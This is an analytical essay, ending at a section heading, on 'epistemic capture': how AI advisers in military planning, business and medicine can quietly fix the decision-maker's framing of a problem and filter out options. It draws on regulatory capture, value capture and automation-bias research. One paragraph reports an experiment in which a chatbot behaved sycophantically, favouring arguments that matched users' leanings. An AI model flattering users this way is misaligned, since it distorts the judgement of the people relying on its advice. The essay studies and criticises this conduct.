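# Epistemic capture: how AI advisers can take over the framing of high-stakes decisions

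## How AI advisers entered high-stakes decisions

An AI adviser is an AI system that analyses a situation and proposes, describes or ranks options for a human who decides. Armed forces, companies and hospitals now use such systems for decisions where a mistake can kill people or lose a great deal of money. One risk is epistemic capture, in which the adviser's framing of the problem may replace the decision-maker's own, so that the person still chooses but can no longer easily notice what the advice left out.

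In an invented example, a general in charge of a small multinational force receives an order to reopen a port within ten days so that ships carrying food can dock. Enemy guns on a headland cover the approach, and the channel is mined. The staff officers who do the general's analysis load the order, the intelligence reports and the list of available units into an AI adviser. A few minutes later they have three plans. Plan A lands troops on the headland to capture the guns. Plan B silences the guns from the air while minesweepers clear the channel. Plan C brings the ships in at night behind a naval escort. In a table scoring the plans for speed, expected casualties and risk, B ranks highest. The general asks some sensible questions, moves a reserve battalion and approves B.

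Each of these plans is a course of action, the military term for a plan put before a commander for decision. Together they make up the option set, the options that reach the decision-maker, as opposed to all that were feasible. Suppose there is a fishing harbour twenty miles down the coast, too shallow for the big ships but deep enough for barges, with a road inland. None of the plans used it, perhaps because the order was worded in terms of reopening the port and the software treated that as the task. A general who had started from "get the food in" might have asked about other harbours. The two starting points differ in their decision frame, a person's picture of what the problem is, which options exist, what counts as success and which facts matter.

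A human staff could also have missed the harbour. Commanders have long chosen among options that other people prepared, and military planning has a formal procedure for preparing them.

### How a staff makes a plan, and where the AI adviser comes in

The US Army's military decision-making process has seven steps. Other Western forces divide the work slightly differently, but the core steps are much the same: receive the mission, analyse it, develop courses of action, compare them, and decide.

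Military planning begins when an order arrives from a higher headquarters. The staff gather maps, intelligence and reports on the state of their own units, and the commander gives early guidance, including how long they have. An AI adviser can do much of the reading at this stage, but summarizing a two-hundred-page order in two pages involves choosing what to leave out.

Mission analysis comes next. The staff identify the tasks stated and implied in the order, the limits that apply and the assumptions they will have to make. They condense this into a short restated mission, which the commander approves and every later step serves. In the port example, "reopen the port" becomes fixed as the problem at this step. An AI adviser that drafts the restated mission therefore helps set the decision frame before anyone has proposed a plan.

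The staff then develop courses of action. Under US doctrine, each one should be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable from the others, and planners discard any that fail. Developing one properly takes a team hours or days, so a commander usually sees only two or three. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can draft many in minutes. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell et al., 2024), a review of military decision support, lists generating courses of action among the uses that officials and vendors have proposed. The US Army's research laboratory has built a prototype called COA-GPT, and the US Air Force has run experiments comparing machine-made plans with human ones.

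To compare the plans, the staff first wargame them, playing each one through move by move against officers who play the enemy. Then they score the plans against weighted criteria. AI can be used in both steps. NATO's Maven Smart System automated the opposing forces' responses in the alliance's exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Losey (2026) reported in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that a senior US Air Force official expects AI to transform wargames in the coming years. The scoring deserves as much attention as the simulated enemy, because the same table may favour Plan B if speed is weighted heavily and Plan C if casualties are.

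Finally, the commander picks a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to work. A human formally makes this decision, but the AI adviser may have written the briefing and the recommendation, and may go on to draft the orders. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such tools "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They reject the common presumption that the tools preserve human judgement because they do not themselves use force. The memo supports this argument with an illustrative case and a list of known failure modes, but does not measure how often the tools change commanders' choices.

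### From written rules to language models

AI advisers are one kind of decision support system, an older and more general term for software that helps people decide. Early systems followed rules written by experts. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics by working through several hundred if-then rules, and a doctor could ask which rules had led to the recommendation.

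A large language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. It will attempt almost any request in ordinary language, including ones its developers never foresaw, whereas a rule-based system handles only the cases its authors wrote rules for. But a language model has no list of rules for users to inspect, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones.

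Probasco and colleagues sort military decision support tools by task. Some provide situational awareness, such as by mapping friendly and enemy forces or spotting odd ship movements. Others help with planning and execution, from resupply to pairing weapons with targets. A third group predicts things like when a part will fail, whether a country is preparing for war, or how likely a plan is to succeed. They are most doubtful about predictions involving human behaviour, because the data are sparse and no physical law constrains the answer.

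The scope of a tool matters as much as its task. One example in the review is a tool that works out from an image which areas an observer, such as a sniper, can see from a given point. Its job is narrow and anyone can check the result. At the other extreme are early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" based on a language model, which would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, generate courses of action and pass commands to a drone. The review raises the concern that operators would push such a product into untested tasks. It also cites research finding that few older tactical or operational models, apart from those grounded in physics, had ever been adequately validated.

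### What is in use in late 2026

US and NATO headquarters use the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines data from many sources into one picture for commanders and speeds up targeting. A five-year contract in 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the top US regional and functional headquarters (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A senior Pentagon official told a conference that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered the department to make it a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the department's planning and budgets.

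Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*, a report on remarks by the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. This consolidation is relevant to epistemic capture because an officer with several separate systems may notice when two of them disagree, and a single shared platform offers fewer chances to do so.

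NATO's operational headquarters committed to Maven in April 2025 (Breaking Defense, *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*, 2025). The alliance's version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is accredited for NATO's classified network. It can run different AI models, including those of Meta and the French company Mistral, so the model producing the advice may change without any change to the interface.

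Officers who have access to an AI system don't always rely on it. Everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, can use Maven, but the American colonel in charge of the rollout complains in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that many mid-ranking officers would rather stick with PowerPoint. In March 2026 a vice admiral at one of NATO's joint commands told Janes (2026) that the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

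The war against Iran was the largest public test of these systems. The United States began its campaign, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. It reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by official count, 13,000 within 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed in March that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" but did not identify them. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." The Pentagon's AI chief has since publicly credited Maven with a part in the 13,000 strikes. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Air Force lieutenant colonel Patricia Brennan writes that Maven identified and prioritised targets, and that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, added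 a layer of reasoning inside it.

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Pentagon had not published the findings of its own inquiry by late November, so it remains unknown how much the AI contributed.

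Thunderforge is closer to the scene with the general. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave the company Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge. Scale AI's partners are Microsoft, which supplies language models, and the defence firm Anduril (DefenseScoop, 2025). The customers are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and the unit said the intended tasks include "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" (Defense One, 2025). According to the contract announcement, AI agents would run simulated wargames and "refine proposed courses of action" (quoted in MeriTalk).

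By October 2026 both commands had the technology, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of defence news. The digest also relays a claim that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. This figure appears in the advertising for an eBook by the vendor, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, and the digest credits the testing only to an unnamed defence research organisation. Even if the figure is right, speed and output quality are little help in judging whether the teams with AI framed the mission differently from the teams without it.

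GenAI.mil is the most ordinary of these systems and has by far the most users. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 to give more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots. It began with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It doesn't include Claude because Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In September, more than 2 million people used the portal in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). It handles only unclassified material, and much of its work is presumably travel forms and memos. But people also use it for planning and policy documents, and a chatbot acts as an AI adviser whenever an officer asks it for three ways to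 solve a problem.

### Finding targets and proposing plans

Much of the public argument about military AI concerns tools that find targets once somebody has decided to strike. Tools that propose courses of action influence an earlier decision, about what the force should try to do and how. If a targeting tool recommends the wrong building, someone can in principle catch the error by checking the building, whereas a set of proposed options may be poor even though nothing in it is false.

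In practice, a system can move from finding targets to planning strikes within one conversation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an analyst who receives a ranked list of targets, picks one and asks for ways to strike it. The system generates courses of action that pair aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the forces already nearby, and the revised plan has a larger blast radius. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on a product that also falls between target-finding and planning.

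Most of what officials and reporters have described about AI in the Iran war concerns targeting. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the fighting continued. Calling this epistemic capture would be a stretch, because commanders counted targets long before they had AI and Feldstein blames the leaders. Still, the episode shows that leaders can have many options of one kind while the purpose of the whole campaign remains unsettled.

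### Why armed forces want AI advisers

Militaries turned to AI advisers partly because satellites, drones, intercepted signals and social media produce far more data than any staff can read. "We're drowning with data," the head of NATO's Maven task force told a conference in Brussels, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications.

Cooper said that AI tools turn work that took hours or days into seconds. Brennan relays a more specific claim from the head of Air Force special operations that threat warnings now reach a cockpit in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. Faster warnings clearly help an aircrew, and they don't harm anyone's framing of a decision. The benefit is less clear in campaign planning, because some of the time AI saves there is time officers used to spend arguing about the problem.

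Headquarters are also short of people. Brennan notes that the US military has spent decades trying to reduce both the manpower and the time needed for each target. The same pressure applies to planning. Building a simulation scenario traditionally takes weeks of specialist coding, but AI agents can do it in hours, according to a Breaking Defense item summarised in *Media Monitor*. If so, a small staff that could once test only one plan could test several, and AI advice might widen the range of options considered.

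Some of the demand for AI advisers rests on the hope of eliminating uncertainty, which no software can do. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement that looks forward to "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". They answer that some uncertainty is irreducible, since a thousand tosses of a fair coin don't help predict the next one, and an enemy's next move is harder to predict than a coin toss. They also recall King Croesus, who asked the oracles whether to attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own.

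Firms and hospitals delegate analysis in much the same way. A chief executive considering an acquisition reads a shortlist prepared by strategy staff or consultants, and an AI adviser can now search the market, draft the shortlist and write the case for each company on it. In a hospital, software may sort the night's scans by urgency before a radiologist opens any of them, or offer a list of possible diagnoses to a doctor with little time for each patient. The stakes and pace differ from those of war, but the decision-maker still works from a list they did not compile. Unlike military campaigns, business and medical decisions recur by the thousand, and the results of many are known within months, so researchers can run experiments that compare people who had the advice with people who did not.

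## What epistemic capture means and what it is not

An experiment that compares people who had AI advice with people who did not can find epistemic capture only if the researchers have decided what would count as capture. The phrase has no settled definition. Some writers on AI and democracy use it for a whole society that has come to see the world through what AI systems select, and economists use close relatives of it for regulators who have started to think like bankers. A definition that suits a commander or a chief executive has to be narrower. As a working definition, an AI adviser has captured a decision-maker when three conditions hold together:

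1. The adviser's decision frame fixes what the problem is, which options are available and how to judge them.
2. The decision-maker does not produce a rival frame, or no longer can.
3. The decision-maker does not notice that this has happened.

The general who approved Plan B without hearing about the fishing harbour may or may not meet these conditions. A general who already thought of the job as getting food in could have noticed that all three plans end with ships in the same port. People with their own frame can compare the advice with it, even if they then follow the advice.

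The requirement that the adviser's frame determine the decision excludes generals who are merely unprepared. If a general has no ideas about the port and the software only forecasts the tides, no adviser has filled the gap. Noticing matters because people often rely knowingly on someone else's framing. A patient who knows they have no view on how to treat a tumour can ask for a second opinion. Likewise, a general who realises that all the plans rest on one reading of the order can have two planners start again, or choose the plan that is easiest to abandon, but a general who hasn't noticed has no reason to do either.

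A single missed option is weak evidence of capture. Suppose a naval officer asks about the fishing harbour. If the general immediately sees that reopening the port was never the real goal, the mistake was an ordinary one that a single question corrected. The headquarters is much closer to capture if the general answers that the harbour is out of scope because the mission is to reopen the port, and nobody present can say why that is the mission.

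### Influence, dependence and capture

Influence is the mildest degree. The advice changes what the decision-maker thinks, as all useful advice does, but they still have a frame of their own to compare it with. In dependence, the decision-maker can no longer produce a rival frame and knows it. In capture, they also can't produce one, but they don't realize it. Some people fall between these degrees because they could still think of a rival frame but have stopped trying. The more prompting they would need to come up with one, the closer they are to capture.

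*Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, helps explain how influence can turn into dependence. A search engine returns a list of sources that the user has to compare and judge, while a chatbot returns one fluent synthesis. The paper argues that users who treat the chatbot as an oracle hand over the job of judging which sources have authority, and that this goes beyond "cognitive offloading" of memory to a transfer of "epistemic agency". The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't measure how often this transfer happens. A person could also hand over all of that work and remain well aware of it, which would be dependence.

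### Regulators who think like bankers

The word "capture" comes from the study of regulation. In the traditional account, an industry gets what it wants from the agency that supervises it by appealing to the regulators' self-interest, through bribes, control over the agency's funds or the prospect of a better-paid job. US financial regulators before the 2007–2008 crisis fit this account badly. They relaxed capital requirements and let investment banks use internal models to calculate their own capital, which suited the banks and left the system more fragile. But *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) points out that the banks also seem to have convinced the regulators that deregulation served the public.

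The economist Willem Buiter called this "cognitive regulatory capture" and used it to explain part of the Federal Reserve's response to the panic. In the passage that Kwak quotes, Buiter describes officials "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of those they regulate. Kwak prefers the term "cultural capture" and proposes that regulators may adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. In one anecdote, staff of the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010. An executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, thinking the employee was one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

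Even the older idea of cultural capture lacks an agreed definition. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviewed 39 studies and found seven descriptions of it and ten proposed mechanisms.

AI advisers could also leave people sincere but no longer independent. The regulators kept all their formal powers and could believe in what they were doing, and a captured general would also sign the orders and believe in them. Kwak expects that cultural capture will usually be impossible to prove, because bad outcomes do not prove that a policy was bad and there are always several explanations for a belief. These limits on evidence apply to AI advice too, but it should be somewhat easier to study because a researcher can give the same problem to two similar staffs and withhold the adviser from one of them. Nobody can do the same with banking regulators by removing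 Wall Street.

Unlike regulatory capture, epistemic capture does not have to serve anyone's interests. The book that contains Kwak's chapter defines regulatory capture as a shift of regulation from the public interest towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An AI adviser can capture a decision without having any interests or intent. The company that sells it may well have both, but the fishing harbour could drop out of the options without anyone gaining. The working definition therefore leaves out who benefits.

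Two of Kwak's mechanisms also transfer poorly, because they depend on a shared background and social contact, which a general and a piece of software don't have. Status may transfer better. Kwak cites research showing that people defer to those with high status even when that status has no bearing on the matter. In one culture, for example, great turtle hunters get more of a hearing than other people. People might similarly defer to a system on how to run a military campaign because it has an excellent record of spotting ships in satellite images. This is a guess, since Kwak's evidence is about people deferring to other people.

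### Value capture

A philosophical version of the idea does not require a scheming industry. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. They encounter a simplified version of those values in their surroundings, often a number, and it comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted to their circumstances. Nguyen gives the example of a couple on a long European holiday who refused to go to the opera with their friend because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits.

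Nguyen's main case is the ranking of US law schools by the magazine *US News & World Report*. According to the sociologists whose research Nguyen draws on, applicants before the rankings had to find out about schools with quite different missions, which pushed them to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most applicants tried to get into the "best" school, as defined by the ranking.

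The scoring table in the port example could have a similar effect. None of its criteria measures how much food reaches people. A note explaining the table's limits might not help much. Nguyen recounts that the United Nations published its Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and tried to improve their rank.

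People may not be able to report that this has happened to them. In what Nguyen calls application capture, a person keeps describing their values in the same words but applies them according to the metric. An academic still says they care about truth but judges each article by its citations. A general who chose between the plans entirely by their scores could sincerely tell an interviewer that the purpose was to feed the city.

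Nguyen does not object to every use of a metric. Someone may count steps for a few months, then ask whether they feel healthier and drop the counter if they don't. They are using a proxy in a controlled way, as is a general who periodically checks the scoring criteria against the purpose of the operation. Under the working definition, the adviser at most influences such a general.

Value capture also includes people who had no settled values and adopted ready-made ones as a shortcut. In epistemic capture, "replacing" the decision-maker's frame should likewise include supplying one before they have formed their own. An AI adviser can do this by summarizing the order before anyone has read it.

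Unlike capture under the working definition, Nguyen's value capture can be knowing and fully consensual. People buy step counters precisely to change their own motivation, and Nguyen locates the harm in the poor fit of standardised values. For a commander, awareness makes a large practical difference because it allows precautions, so it makes sense to call the knowing cases "dependence" and keep "capture" for cases where the person is unaware.

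### Options that never appear

People most easily confuse capture with automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves. Some recent work on military AI separates automation bias from framing. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, lists automation, rationalisation and framing biases as related but distinct risks. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish the objection that decision support systems worsen automation bias from the objection that they affect judgement through framing.

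In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes automation bias from the "triage trap". Talbert describes automation bias as "misweighting visible options", as when a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. In the triage trap, the system shows only one target, which the commander can approve or refuse without ever seeing the others. Talbert argues that the two failures need different remedies. Training people to be sceptical of a recommendation may help with automation bias, but it does not reveal the targets the system left out.

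The triage trap is a form of option filtering, the removal of options before the decision-maker sees them. It overlaps with epistemic capture but is not the same thing. A general who thinks of the task as delivering food may notice that a plan is missing, and the adviser has then filtered the options without capturing the general's framing. Capture can also occur when the general sees every option. Suppose the adviser had included the fishing harbour as Plan D but ranked it last because the table scored plans by how soon the port would reopen. The general would have seen the option and dismissed it by a standard the adviser had set.

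Talbert contrasts the triage trap with two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Patriot air defence system shot down friendly aircraft. The system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F-18 as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. In Talbert's reading, the Patriot crews gave too little weight to evidence they could see that contradicted the system.

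The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found some support for this reading, along with other causes. According to its report summary, the operators were "trained to trust the system's software", but the equipment for telling friend from foe also performed very poorly, and weak communications could leave a battery "very much alone". The Patriots' largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq they engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in skies where coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

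The F-18 incident fits Talbert's contrast less well than the Tornado incident. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), written by an Army engineering psychologist with decades of experience of the system, describes both in detail. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire at once. The interceptor searched for the missile and found the F-18.

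An Army board later concluded there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and does not believe the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18. If he is right, "friendly jet" was hardly a visible option for them. A crew with seconds to act can miss an option that is present in the data, so one accident may involve both the misweighting and the disappearance of an option.

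Neither shootdown shows epistemic capture, since the crews had to identify an object quickly and nobody expected them to rethink the problem. The Army's behaviour in the preceding decade is a closer parallel. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about pitfalls of automation in air defence and argued for caution in using Patriot's automatic mode, but "got nowhere". Decision-makers did not take up his view, so the presence of dissent is not enough for an institution to resist capture.

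Many experiments on automation bias cannot settle whether capture occurs, because the experimenter sets the question in advance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, compares how West Point cadets and civilians identify targets with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. This kind of task can show how much weight people give to advice, but participants have little chance to decide that they should be answering a different question.

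### Other neighbours of capture

Anchoring is the tendency for the first figure a person sees to influence their later estimates. If the adviser predicts 200 casualties for Plan B, the staff's own estimate may stay close to 200. Talbert worries that an AI system's confidence scores have this effect. An anchored staff can still be asking the right question, even if its answer is poor, whereas a captured staff may estimate casualties perfectly for three plans that don't address the real problem.

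Manipulation involves somebody trying to steer a person by bypassing their judgement. An enemy who tampered with the adviser so that it hid the harbour would be manipulating the general, and this might lead to epistemic capture of the headquarters. But capture can also happen without a manipulator. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, mentions manipulation alongside "cognitive deskilling" and "epistemic drift" as dangers of AI systems that shape what people know.

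Deskilling, or loss of skill, can cause capture. A staff that has not analysed a mission unaided for three years may be unable to produce a rival frame. If they know this, they can avoid capture by bringing in planners who are still in practice. A staff whose skills are intact can still be captured if operations always move too fast for them to use those skills.

In sycophancy, the influence runs in the other direction, and the AI system bends towards what the user already thinks. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and decision problems from 30 domains. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the problem with a chatbot. Even without instructions to be more sycophantic, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning than if it opposed it. Sycophancy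 and capture can coexist. An adviser might flatter the general's preference for Plan B while its framing limits the choice to A, B and C.

"Epistemia", a newer term from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc's *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), means that plausible language takes the place of evaluation, so that people have "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". This is mainly a problem of accepting answers without checking them. A diligent staff could avoid epistemia by verifying every distance, tide and unit strength in Plan B, and still never ask whether they needed the port.

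### Capture does not require much autonomy

Debates about military AI are often about how much the machine may do by itself. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay published by the US National Defense University, sets out five levels of autonomy and the expected effect of each on human thinking.

| Level | What the AI system does | What the human does | Expected effect on human thinking |
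|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decides directly | Analysis improves and stays under human control |
| 2. Advisory | Prioritises options, predicts outcomes, shapes courses of action | Holds primary authority while relying on the AI system | Framing begins to affect perception before deliberation |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set bounds | Oversees and can intervene | People offload thinking and engage less deeply |
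| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within a defined mission | Designs and authorises beforehand | Apparent reliability encourages deference |
| 5. High | Directs its own actions in complex environments | Provides strategic oversight away from the action | Human judgement is absent at the point of action |

The AI adviser in the port example belongs at the advisory level, where Annett and Giordano expect a "narrowing of decision space" and early bias. They call for people at this level to question the system's assumptions and logic. Requiring human approval for every action would not remove the risk, because a human already approves every action at the advisory level.

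The table probably separates the levels too neatly. It places the offloading of thought at the supervisory level, but a staff that lets software draft the restated mission has offloaded some thinking even though the software still only advises. Annett and Giordano also write that early intelligence and surveillance systems have already demonstrated how machine-curated options narrow the decision space. They name no system and give no figures, so this is better read as their informed judgement than as a measurement.

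### Hard cases

Suppose the adviser's frame is correct because the road from the fishing harbour has washed away and reopening the port is the only way to get the food in. The general may still be captured under the working definition, which concerns the decision-maker's relationship to the frame and does not depend on whether the frame is correct. Kwak's point about bad outcomes also applies in reverse, since a good outcome does not prove that anyone exercised independent judgement. Traditional regulatory capture, by contrast, requires harm to the public interest. Whether capture by a correct adviser is morally troubling is a separate question from whether it has occurred.

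A commander might also have endorsed the adviser's frame on reflection. If the commander did reflect, by considering a serious alternative and rejecting it, this is influence rather than capture. If the commander would have agreed but never reflected, the capture may be harmless on this occasion, but the ability to correct a bad frame is still missing. Asking the commander afterwards can mislead, because someone who has absorbed the adviser's criteria will use them when reflecting and so approve of the result. The endorsement means more if the commander can compare the advice with an independent baseline, a problem statement and options that people produced without the AI adviser.

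An adviser that only mirrors the commander's own frame does not capture anyone, because it has replaced nothing. It can still do damage by making one opinion look like two. But pure mirroring is probably rare, because an adviser that adopts a person's wording usually has to fill in what the wording leaves out. In the port example, the phrase "reopen the port" came from higher headquarters, and the adviser turned it into three plans and a set of scoring criteria that no human had chosen. If the general then treats those as what the order said, the frame is now mostly the adviser's, even though it started with headquarters' words.

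The last case is a commander who knows about the dependence but cannot escape it. The headquarters has lost its planners to budget cuts, the deadline is ten days away, and no one is left to draw up a rival plan. However severe, this is dependence and not capture, because the commander can still warn superiors, ask for more time or hold back a larger reserve than the plan calls for. But the commander has to apply that awareness to the decision at hand. Officers who agree that everyone relies on the software too much may still be captured if they go into the briefing and take "reopen the port" as a plain description of the problem.

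## How control of the options steers a choice

An AI adviser can determine what a commander does without changing what the commander wants, because people can choose only among the plans they know about.

Militia in a border town are firing rockets into a neighbouring country, whose army has five feasible plans to stop them. Each plan has a score out of 10 for military effect and another for restraint, meaning how well it spares civilians and avoids a wider war. The commander weights the two scores equally, but the AI adviser weights military effect at 0.8 and restraint at 0.2, perhaps because its developers measured success by targets destroyed.

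| Plan | Military effect | Restraint | Score by the commander's weights | Score by the adviser's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| E | 4 | 10 | 7.0 | 5.2 |

The adviser shows its top three plans, A, B and C, and recommends A. The commander finds A too brutal and picks B, which is the best plan on the list by the commander's own weights, scoring 6.0 against 5.5 for each of the others. Having rejected the recommendation for a milder plan, the commander feels in charge. But two plans that were not on the list, D and E, score higher than B by the same weights, and E scores 7.0, a full point more.

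The commander overruled the adviser but still chose an option that the adviser rated almost as highly as its first choice. By the adviser's weights, B scores only 0.4 below A, while E, which the commander would have picked from the full set of options, scores 2.4 below A.

The choice of B also reveals little about the commander. Anyone who gives military effect less than two-thirds of the weight will prefer B to A, and C is never better than B. A commander who put nine-tenths of the weight on restraint would therefore have picked B from this list too, but would have lost five points instead of one. Someone who saw only the list and the choice could not tell these two commanders apart. So overruling a recommendation does not show independence, though a headquarters that tracks how often its officers override the software would count this episode as a good sign.

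A modest change in the adviser's weights would have prevented the loss. With a weight of 0.65 on military effect, the adviser's top three would have been B, A and E, and the commander would have chosen E. At any weight above two-thirds, E drops off the list. In both cases the commander sees three plans and a recommendation, and can't tell from them whether the weight is above or below two-thirds. A list of four plans would have halved the loss, because the commander would have chosen D.

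So far this is only option filtering, since the commander still judges the plans by an independent standard.

### What recommendations reveal about an adviser

Economists have started to model choices in which an AI system selects the options. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) describes an adviser that may misread the menu before making a recommendation. In the paper's example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation in the economics literature and has particular journals in mind. The AI system interprets "economics literature" more broadly and recommends an article from a political science journal. An adviser can also interpret a menu too narrowly, as the software in the port example may have done when it left out the fishing harbour. The user sees the recommendation but not how the adviser interpreted the menu.

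The basic model assumes only that enlarging the menu never removes anything from that reading. In symbols, if menu S is part of menu T, then I(S), the set of options the adviser considers when the user asks about S, is part of I(T). This means the user can sometimes infer the adviser's ranking from its recommendations. Suppose the adviser recommends the fishing harbour when the general asks about small harbours, and the main port when the general asks about all harbours. It must have considered the fishing harbour both times, so it ranks the main port higher. But if it never recommends the fishing harbour, the general cannot tell whether it ranks the harbour low or has never considered it.

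Kops and Tsakas also show that several rankings can fit the same recommendations, so an adviser's recommendations may all suit the user even though its preferences differ from the user's. Under a stricter assumption, the recommendations reveal both which options the adviser considers and how it ranks them. Fully checking that an adviser meets this assumption would require seeing its recommendation from every possible menu, which means 31 menus for five plans and more than a million for twenty. The results are mathematical and apply equally to a human adviser with a distorted view of the world.

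Letting software select the options can also help. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models consumers who, without AI, compare two products hosted by an online platform. With an AI assistant, they still compare two products and make the choice themselves, but the assistant can search beyond the platform and may change which two they compare. Similarly, a commander who saw three plans before the software arrived and three afterwards can't tell from the number of plans whether the list has got better or worse.

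### Questions that never come up

Political scientists studied this kind of control long before people used software to prepare their options. In the early 1960s, sociologists who studied American communities kept finding that a few people held most of the power, while political scientists kept finding that many people shared it. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) took up the dispute, and its follow-up, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), argues that researchers who study only decisions overlook the issues that never come up for decision. Powerful people can use a community's values, institutions and procedures to limit decisions to "safe" issues, which Bachrach and Baratz call "nondecision-making".

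One of their cases comes from a study of a small town that the researchers called Springdale. The school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled every issue by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. Nobody had to vote them down. Bachrach and Baratz acknowledge that the town's leaders may have kept these barriers in place "indirectly and unconsciously". A staff officer who thinks of the fishing harbour, but sees a scoring table with no line for food delivered, may keep quiet for a similar reason.

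Bachrach and Baratz answer the objection that nobody can observe something that did not happen by arguing that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the rules that suppress it. Similarly, a commander cannot find Plan E by studying Plans A, B and C, but another planner might propose it, and someone could inspect the AI adviser's weights.

The analogy has limits. Bachrach and Baratz reserve the word "power" for conflicts in which one side gives way because it fears a penalty, and an AI adviser threatens nobody. Their account of manipulation, in which one party disguises its demand on the other, doesn't fit an adviser with badly chosen weights either. The Springdale administrators knew what they were holding back, whereas the people in a headquarters may never have thought of Plan E.

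### Take it or leave it

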